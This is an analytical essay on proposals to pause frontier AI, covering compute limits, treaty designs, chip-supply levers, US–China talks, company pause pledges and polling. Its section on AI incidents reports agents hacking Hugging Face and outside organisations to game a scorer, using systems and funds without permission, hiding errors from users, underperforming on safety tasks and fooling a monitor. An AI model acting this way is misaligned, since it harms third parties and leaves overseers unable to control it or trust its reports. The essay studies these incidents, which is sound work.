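This is the team's main reason for restricting research. If the ban cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the total gain over five years would be less than a factor of 4, and the limits might need only small adjustments. Nobody knows whether a ban could slow progress that much. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. That would keep the limit up to date, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

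The draft also assumes that existing models can't do much AI research. That was reasonable in August 2025 but is less so now that Anthropic has automated some of its alignment research. The MIRI team warns that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive than controlling training.

Medium-sized secret sites matter most. The team assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so N chips would reach the limit in about 10^9/N seconds.

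| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very low |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Fairly high |
| 16 | 2 years | High |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, and the MIRI team isn't sure that anyone would find it. The team estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred such clusters.

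But a model just over the limit would be weaker than many that people already use. A run 100 times larger would take those 1,000 chips more than three years, and everyone involved would have to keep it secret for that long. Small hidden clusters become dangerous mainly if training methods improve a great deal or someone learns to join many clusters together, so the danger from secret sites depends on whether the research ban works.

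Military data centres are harder to check. The draft lets governments limit foreign inspectors' physical access to sensitive sites, because governments would probably refuse to sign otherwise. A state that wanted to cheat would naturally choose one of those sites.

### Outsiders and enforcers

If the United States stopped alone, the MIRI team thinks the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The draft would encourage other states to join by reserving large chip clusters for members. This could persuade most of them, because very few countries can make advanced chips. Members would pressure a country that still refused, first with sanctions and eventually with force.

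The team's precedents for using force are the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, and an attack on a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war. The threat of force therefore can't reliably make the two leading members keep to the agreement. Each would have to believe that a race was more dangerous to itself than a halt, as in those of Grace's games where a player does best by refraining if its rival also refrains.

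Enforcement would also give governments a good deal of power over their citizens. Governments would register chips, read training code, watch where researchers work and punish people for publishing. American law already makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. The draft would apply similar secrecy to a much larger field.

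The United States and China would receive everything the technical body learned. The council judges attacks on other countries after they happen and decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Other countries would have this power only if they joined the council.

The MIRI team replies that continuing the race would concentrate power far more than a halt would, since perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence if a private company managed to align it. The team also recommends narrow legal powers, shared control and public reporting. The reply is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly close, because someone who expects it in 50 years would be accepting decades of surveillance to stop a distant threat.

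The permanent tyranny that Belrose feared is less likely under this design, because two rival governments would do much of the checking themselves. A more likely danger is that one of them would use the agreement as an excuse for an attack it already wanted to make. The draft forbids this, but the veto makes the rule hard to enforce.

### Stopping the supply of chips

PauseAI also proposes a route that needs no treaty. It argues that if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped work, the entire AI industry would pause. Campaigners could lobby the firms or the governments with power over them.

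TSMC is a better target than Nvidia or ASML for a pause in the supply of AI chips. It makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can use the process behind most AI chips. If Nvidia stopped, TSMC could still make Google's AI chips. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, at least for a time. If TSMC stopped, the chips in existing data centres would keep working, but AI chips typically last only a few years, so the pause would begin as a slowdown and tighten as they wore out. None of the three firms has a commercial reason to stop, so governments are more promising to lobby.

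Al Ramiah and colleagues, including PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma and an AI Safety Camp project lead, worked out what governments would need for a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would have a built-in cap on operations, or would stop working unless their owners renewed a licence. A global registry would track each chip, sellers would verify their buyers' identities, and governments could set production quotas. The group compares its scheme to income tax, in which employers withhold tax before paying workers and auditors look for evasion later.

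Licences would be especially useful because they would give governments some control over chips after their sale. But some of the hardware isn't ready, and chips already in use would need new equipment before a licence could be used to switch them off. Each year of delay therefore adds to the number of chips that would need this equipment.

The United States already uses the chip supply chain against China, but to stay ahead in AI rather than to halt its development. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese firms can buy under licence, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on their use of chips abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to build its own chips. He thinks China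 is many years behind. If it catches up, stopping production at TSMC will no longer stop every AI developer, so US restrictions may make a halt harder to enforce by pushing China to make its own chips.

### How a halt would end

Most work on agreements to limit AI concerns the limits themselves, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how to lift them and finds few useful precedents. None of the treaties he compares, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, states what would have to happen for its purpose to be achieved. Most instead have rules for members who want to leave early.

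Finke graded several possible conditions for raising a compute limit:

| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

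"Medium" seems generous for the absence of incidents, because a treaty that keeps models weak might prevent incidents without making stronger models any safer. Finke also points out that someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

Progress in safety is the best condition for raising the limit, but someone would have to turn it into a test. Finke describes one test of whether people could trick a model into giving harmful answers. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the original test had been the treaty's condition, governments would have raised the limit too early.

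Finke therefore recommends choosing the conditions later. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation worked out what should replace it. If members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer before committing to any cuts. Unlike the convention, Finke's plan would impose a limit from the start. Finke would then raise the limit in steps, which might also release a compute overhang gradually.

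Members could leave on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave before an outsider overtook it. The other members would get much less warning than the 12 months in the MIRI draft, and the departing member would not have to surrender its chips.

The two designs differ most when members disagree. Finke's limit expires unless members agree to keep it, so any one government can end the halt by refusing. The MIRI draft has no end date and requires the council's consensus for lasting changes, so one government's objection can keep the limits in force as long as the others don't withdraw. The MIRI team would want a years-long record of solving alignment problems before the limits are lifted, and thinks this could take decades.

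A government unsure about the danger would find Finke's version much easier to sign. Its weakness is that AI companies would know the limit's expiry date. Finke warns that if they expected the limit to lapse, they could spend its last years preparing for a burst of development.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The MIRI team doesn't expect states to sign its agreement now. It wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough, though it believes leaders would act if they understood the danger. In the meantime it sketches a path of six stages:

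1. The two countries make a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and other dangers.
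6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Diplomats have started on the first two stages. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump prefers that term for all AI, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing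 a ban on superintelligence.

The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel. It also left open which incidents would count and what each country would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Such reporting would be useful preparation for a halt, since officials can't tell a foreign government about a domestic accident they haven't heard about.

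Trump ruled out a slowdown right after the summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China by at least a year. Finke puts the lead at about seven months. A halt would require the United States to stop using its lead, whatever the size.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which said that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed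 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The same week, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

So far the two countries have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and, at least orally, to keep people in charge of weapons, but not to limit any training run. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, a campaign for the full treaty has little chance with the present governments. Advance notice of large training runs would be a more modest request, since neither country would have to give up its competitive position. Inspectors would also need the same information later to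 enforce a limit.

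## AI incidents and company promises as evidence

No treaty is in prospect, so each AI company mostly decides for itself whether to stop a training run. Before July 2026, campaigners had to predict how well the companies would control their most capable models and what the companies would do if control failed. Since then, campaigners have been able to cite actual events, as the nonprofits that sued in November did.

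### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by operating software on their own, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

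The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained login credentials and some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

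The agents' motive was to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the correct answers, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

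Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. Another stopped because it had no authorisation to harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Wijk and colleagues could examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. They could not run tests on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. The largest gap is why the OpenAI leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what was going on, although one team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI was still reviewing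 this when it published its account.

### Four cases involving Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. In all four cases a contractor's hacking exercise was open to the internet by mistake, although the instructions stated that it wasn't. Anthropic describes the harm in its September assessment:

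- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

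In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that its models read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, and its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

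The three incidents in the first search involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Attacks were therefore rare mainly because the models were rarely in that situation, which may become more common as companies give agents longer and harder tasks.

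### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) covers an earlier batch, in which one model wrote itself hidden notes to conceal its errors from users.

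Most of these cases caused little harm, but some of the models produced text questioning whether their actions were ethical and then went ahead. The scoring again partly explains this. In the hospital case, an automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to happen again.

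Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often such incidents happen. The company told reporters that the first six reports were not a full account and did not show how frequent incidents are. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, the company has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so the published cases probably cover only part of that activity.

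A case from November is harder to explain. In a coding test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the marking criteria when the tasks were presented as work on AI capabilities, but about 10% when matched tasks were presented as safety research. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to hold back, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Marcus Williams thinks the model may have found the safety tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Soares took the result as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off.

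### Loss of control or poor containment

Soares concludes that developers cannot control what they build, and most campaigners draw the same conclusion from the whole record. The alternative interpretation is that the tests were badly set up, and that the companies found, disclosed and fixed the faults. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face case more a story about containment than about an attacker.

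There is good evidence for the containment view. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The tendency to break into infrastructure also fell by a factor of over 100 in some tests when OpenAI added the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended.

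Companies found and disclosed only some of the problems themselves. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, three days before the alert that OpenAI says led it to the agents. Martin reports that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face. Reuters later revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

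Better safeguards have not ended these incidents. After July OpenAI cut many of its models' possible routes to the internet, but in September a model in training got out again and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had other agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every remaining service. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in a separate case in Britain, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after government testers had deliberately given it internet access. Poor isolation can't explain that case.

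These events prove that developers failed to control some of their models, but not that nobody could have controlled them. Most of the behaviour had a narrow purpose. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned tasks or tried to hide what it did. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents tried to fool the scorer but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. The incidents are weak evidence that AI will seek power for its own sake, but much better evidence that a capable agent with an impossible task may try to get past other people's security to complete it.

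That is enough to support a slowdown, or a pause until monitoring covers all such work, but not a permanent ban. The containment view is not very comforting either, because it depends on companies switching on every safeguard every time while their models get better at finding gaps. OpenAI had left its monitor off during a test of hacking ability, even though the need for it there was fairly obvious.

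More incidents could settle some of this, especially any that occur with every safeguard running. But campaigners depend on the companies to report them. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions in drafting the report. If campaigners treat every voluntary disclosure as an admission of guilt, companies will have a reason to publish less. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem.

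### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic explicitly promised to stop building its tools if it believed that their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them, as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute put it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers didn't. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

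This is the "less careful rival" argument that Grace tested with her games, and it may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the promise. A commitment to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave this one up as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, also of the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. A researcher who left Anthropic in September judged the motives less harshly but was no more hopeful. In Fortune (2026), he described colleagues who understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

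Companies other than Anthropic have also backed away from earlier limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a report that found companies working with the military after broadly prohibiting such work.

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had already reported three break-ins, and within weeks of this statement it described them as more severe than any misbehaviour it had previously disclosed.

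On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's central charge that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

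The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the statement adds no new facts about Anthropic's models. Its signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so it is also poor evidence of support for a halt. Anthropic had already said in its September assessment that it supports slowing frontier development if the slowdown is coordinated and verifiable. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay to the company's next model. He may have decided on it earlier, but the delay shows that Anthropic will still slow down alone to some extent, even without a binding promise.

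### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has gone further and twice paused some of its most important work. Both pauses involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| | August 2026 | September to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | A research model gained limited internet access |
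| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| Conditions on restarting | More isolation and monitoring | No live internet access during frontier training |

The pauses show that a leading company can stop even if its rivals don't. OpenAI accepted what it called significant cost and delays, moved staff to security and alignment, and resumed. But a long pause would set a company back much more than a short one. Two pauses totalling 25 days would use up about a seventh of the six-month lead over China that the MIRI team estimated. A year-long pause would use up all of it, and OpenAI's American rivals are much closer behind than China is.

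The pauses were also narrower than a halt, because OpenAI went on selling its existing models and doing other research while it repaired known faults. Campaigners who want a pause until alignment is solved are asking companies to stop without knowing when, or whether, that will happen. Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows whether it would agree to such a pause.

OpenAI alone decided when to restart. One of the August triggers, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was a threshold in the company's own safety rules, which it was rewriting at the time. OpenAI says it will keep frontier training without internet access until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

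One of its new rules is more definite. If staff receive a severe alert about a model's behaviour and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity concerned. This promise is easier to believe than Anthropic's old one because it has a clear deadline and requires little sacrifice. But it covers only single runs and doesn't stop the company from building a more capable model next.

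The order of events suggests that outside pressure is necessary, even though no law or treaty forced either pause. An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, but the company still ran the July tests. It paused only after Hugging Face had gone public about the attack and OpenAI's part in it was known around the world. OpenAI's leaders also learned how serious the problem was at about that time, so publicity may not have been decisive. The September pause is better evidence of self-restraint because it followed a much smaller breach, but by then governments, journalists and campaigners were watching OpenAI closely.

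## Surveys and experiments on public support and protest

The outside pressure on AI companies depends on how many people want a slowdown and what they will do to get one. PauseAI believes that opinion is already on its side. It says that 86% of AI researchers think the control problem is real and important, and that "by far most people" want AI slowed down. It blames the absence of a pause on race dynamics, a lack of urgency, and a human tendency not to take in how bad things could get.

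### What AI researchers think

The newest large survey of AI researchers gives little support to the idea that most of them are preoccupied with losing control of AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports on a questionnaire sent in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had recently written AI preprints. It analyses 4,260 replies, which came from 4.3% of the people invited. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

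Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were at least as great, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey.

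O'Donovan and colleagues go a bit too far in inferring that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone might still name misinformation, because it is happening now. The team did not ask for probabilities because they think probabilities hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

The best source for median estimates is still the October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted. Each respondent was randomly given one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

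| Probability that... | Median answer |
|---|---|
| future AI advances cause it | 5% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

The last estimate should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Changing the wording doubled the estimate, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

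Grace has argued for slowing AI down, so she isn't neutral. Much of the survey's money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also fund work on AI risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, said the survey emphasised "baseless speculation" about extinction without naming a mechanism. In her *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace answers the related charge that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. I find this convincing about who took part, but the questions are still vague.

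Worry about AI is also a poor predictor of whether a researcher wants it slowed. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make people "most optimistic for humanity's future". Much slower progress was chosen by 5% and somewhat slower by 30%, while 27% preferred the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. They told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of less careful rivals getting ahead can't explain why so few wanted a slowdown.

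Researchers' views may have changed since the break-ins of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a survey that the news site Cybernews ran that October. Nearly 40% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly, slightly more than the 35% in 2023. With so few respondents, though, the true share could easily be 30% or 50%.

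### Where the 86% comes from

PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* attributes the 86% figure to the same 2023 survey. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a highly capable AI may follow its instructions to the letter and produce results nobody intended. They then answered the question "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" In the published results, 13% called it among the most important problems in the field and 41% called it very important, a total of 54%. PauseAI seems to have reached 86% by also counting respondents who called it "moderately important".

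So the claim is defensible, but it suggests more alarm than respondents expressed. Most also didn't think working on Russell's problem was more valuable at present than working on other problems in AI. PauseAI could make a stronger case with another result from the survey, that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But that result only shows support for research, and most AI companies would say they support it too.

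Some researchers may be unconcerned about catastrophic risks from AI because they don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, and the least concerned were those least familiar with ideas from AI safety. If so, projects that explain those ideas to researchers might make more of them concerned. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

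### What the public says about slowing and stopping

PauseAI's claim about the public has better support, at least in the United States. It comes from a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

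Pollsters with no stake in the matter have since found similar results. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press-NORC Center that AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the speed was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure.

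Polls about an actual halt vary much more. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports on a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and names no other sponsor. In the same month, the London company Public First ran a poll for Politico that asked about a pause. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports those from five other countries. Campaigners paid for the other two polls in the table. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed Americans, and ControlAI commissioned YouGov to survey the British.

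| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause, since AI is good enough now, to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
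| The same poll in Britain | More than 2,000 adults | The same | 51% pause |
| The same poll in Germany | More than 2,000 adults | The same | 45% pause |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| YouGov for ControlAI, 2025 | British adults | Outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% support |

The first two polls were taken in the same country in the same month, but their results differ by 20 points. One sampled voters and the other adults, but that explains little of the gap, which is almost as large within one party. Data for Progress found 63% support among Republicans, while in Politico's poll only 44% of people who had voted for Donald Trump chose a pause. A more likely reason is that Data for Progress asked people whether they liked a proposal, while Public First made them choose between a pause and the benefits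 of continuing. Voters in a real campaign will hear about both the proposal and those benefits, so 48% is probably the better guide.

Politico's poll also shows that people who fear AI do not always support a pause. In the United States, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Comparing the 63% with the share who chose a pause shows that at least 15% of Americans saw such a risk but did not choose one. InfoCom reports a similar pattern elsewhere. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and no more than 51% chose a pause.

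Support also falls as proposals become more specific. In AIPI polling that PauseAI lists, 70% of Americans wanted to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities and 14% didn't. PauseAI wants an international treaty, but only 49% supported one banning smarter-than-human AI, while 20% opposed it. Support was 21 points lower and opposition only 6 points higher, so the drop in support seems to come mostly from people who were unsure about a treaty.

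### China, jobs and medicine

The clearest way to measure how mentioning China affects support would be to ask two random halves of a sample the same question, mentioning China to only one half. Most published polls mention China to everyone, so they show which side more respondents favor but not how many change their answer because China is mentioned.

In several polls, most US respondents preferred caution to racing ahead on AI. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority in an April 2026 survey chose stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. In 2023, AIPI tested five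 versions of the argument that the United States should build advanced AI before China does, and Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that most respondents rejected every one.

But almost anybody can favour a "careful approach", including the head of an AI company. The argument about China wins much more support when the alternative is stopping. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 Americans for CBS News that September, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, but they still wanted to slow down. It is hard for one policy to satisfy all these wishes unless China slows down too, which gives campaigners a reason to ask for an agreement rather than American restraint alone. Nearly half of Trump's voters told Politico's pollsters that the United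 States must not fall behind, even if keeping its lead means taking risks.

In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers. Public First's question comes closest to testing how hopes for medicine affect support for a pause, though the "significant benefits" it offered were unspecified. A question that promised a cancer treatment might well bring support below 48%.

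CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects, and that concern about jobs is especially strong among those who want the government to restrict AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Campaigners can find many allies among worried workers, though a pause on training larger models would not protect jobs that existing models can already do.

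### From agreement to action

People can agree with a pollster about AI without caring much about it. Until recently, very few cared enough to raise it unprompted. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 1% or fewer mentioned advances in computers and technology. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that even the participants in its forecasting survey for 2025, who follow AI closely, overestimated how much AI would matter to the public.

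That has probably changed during 2026, with data centres now an issue in major elections, but it is still hard to vote for a pause. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but few think either party is better at it. A voter who wants a pause and also cares about taxes, abortion or immigration will usually choose a candidate based on those other issues.

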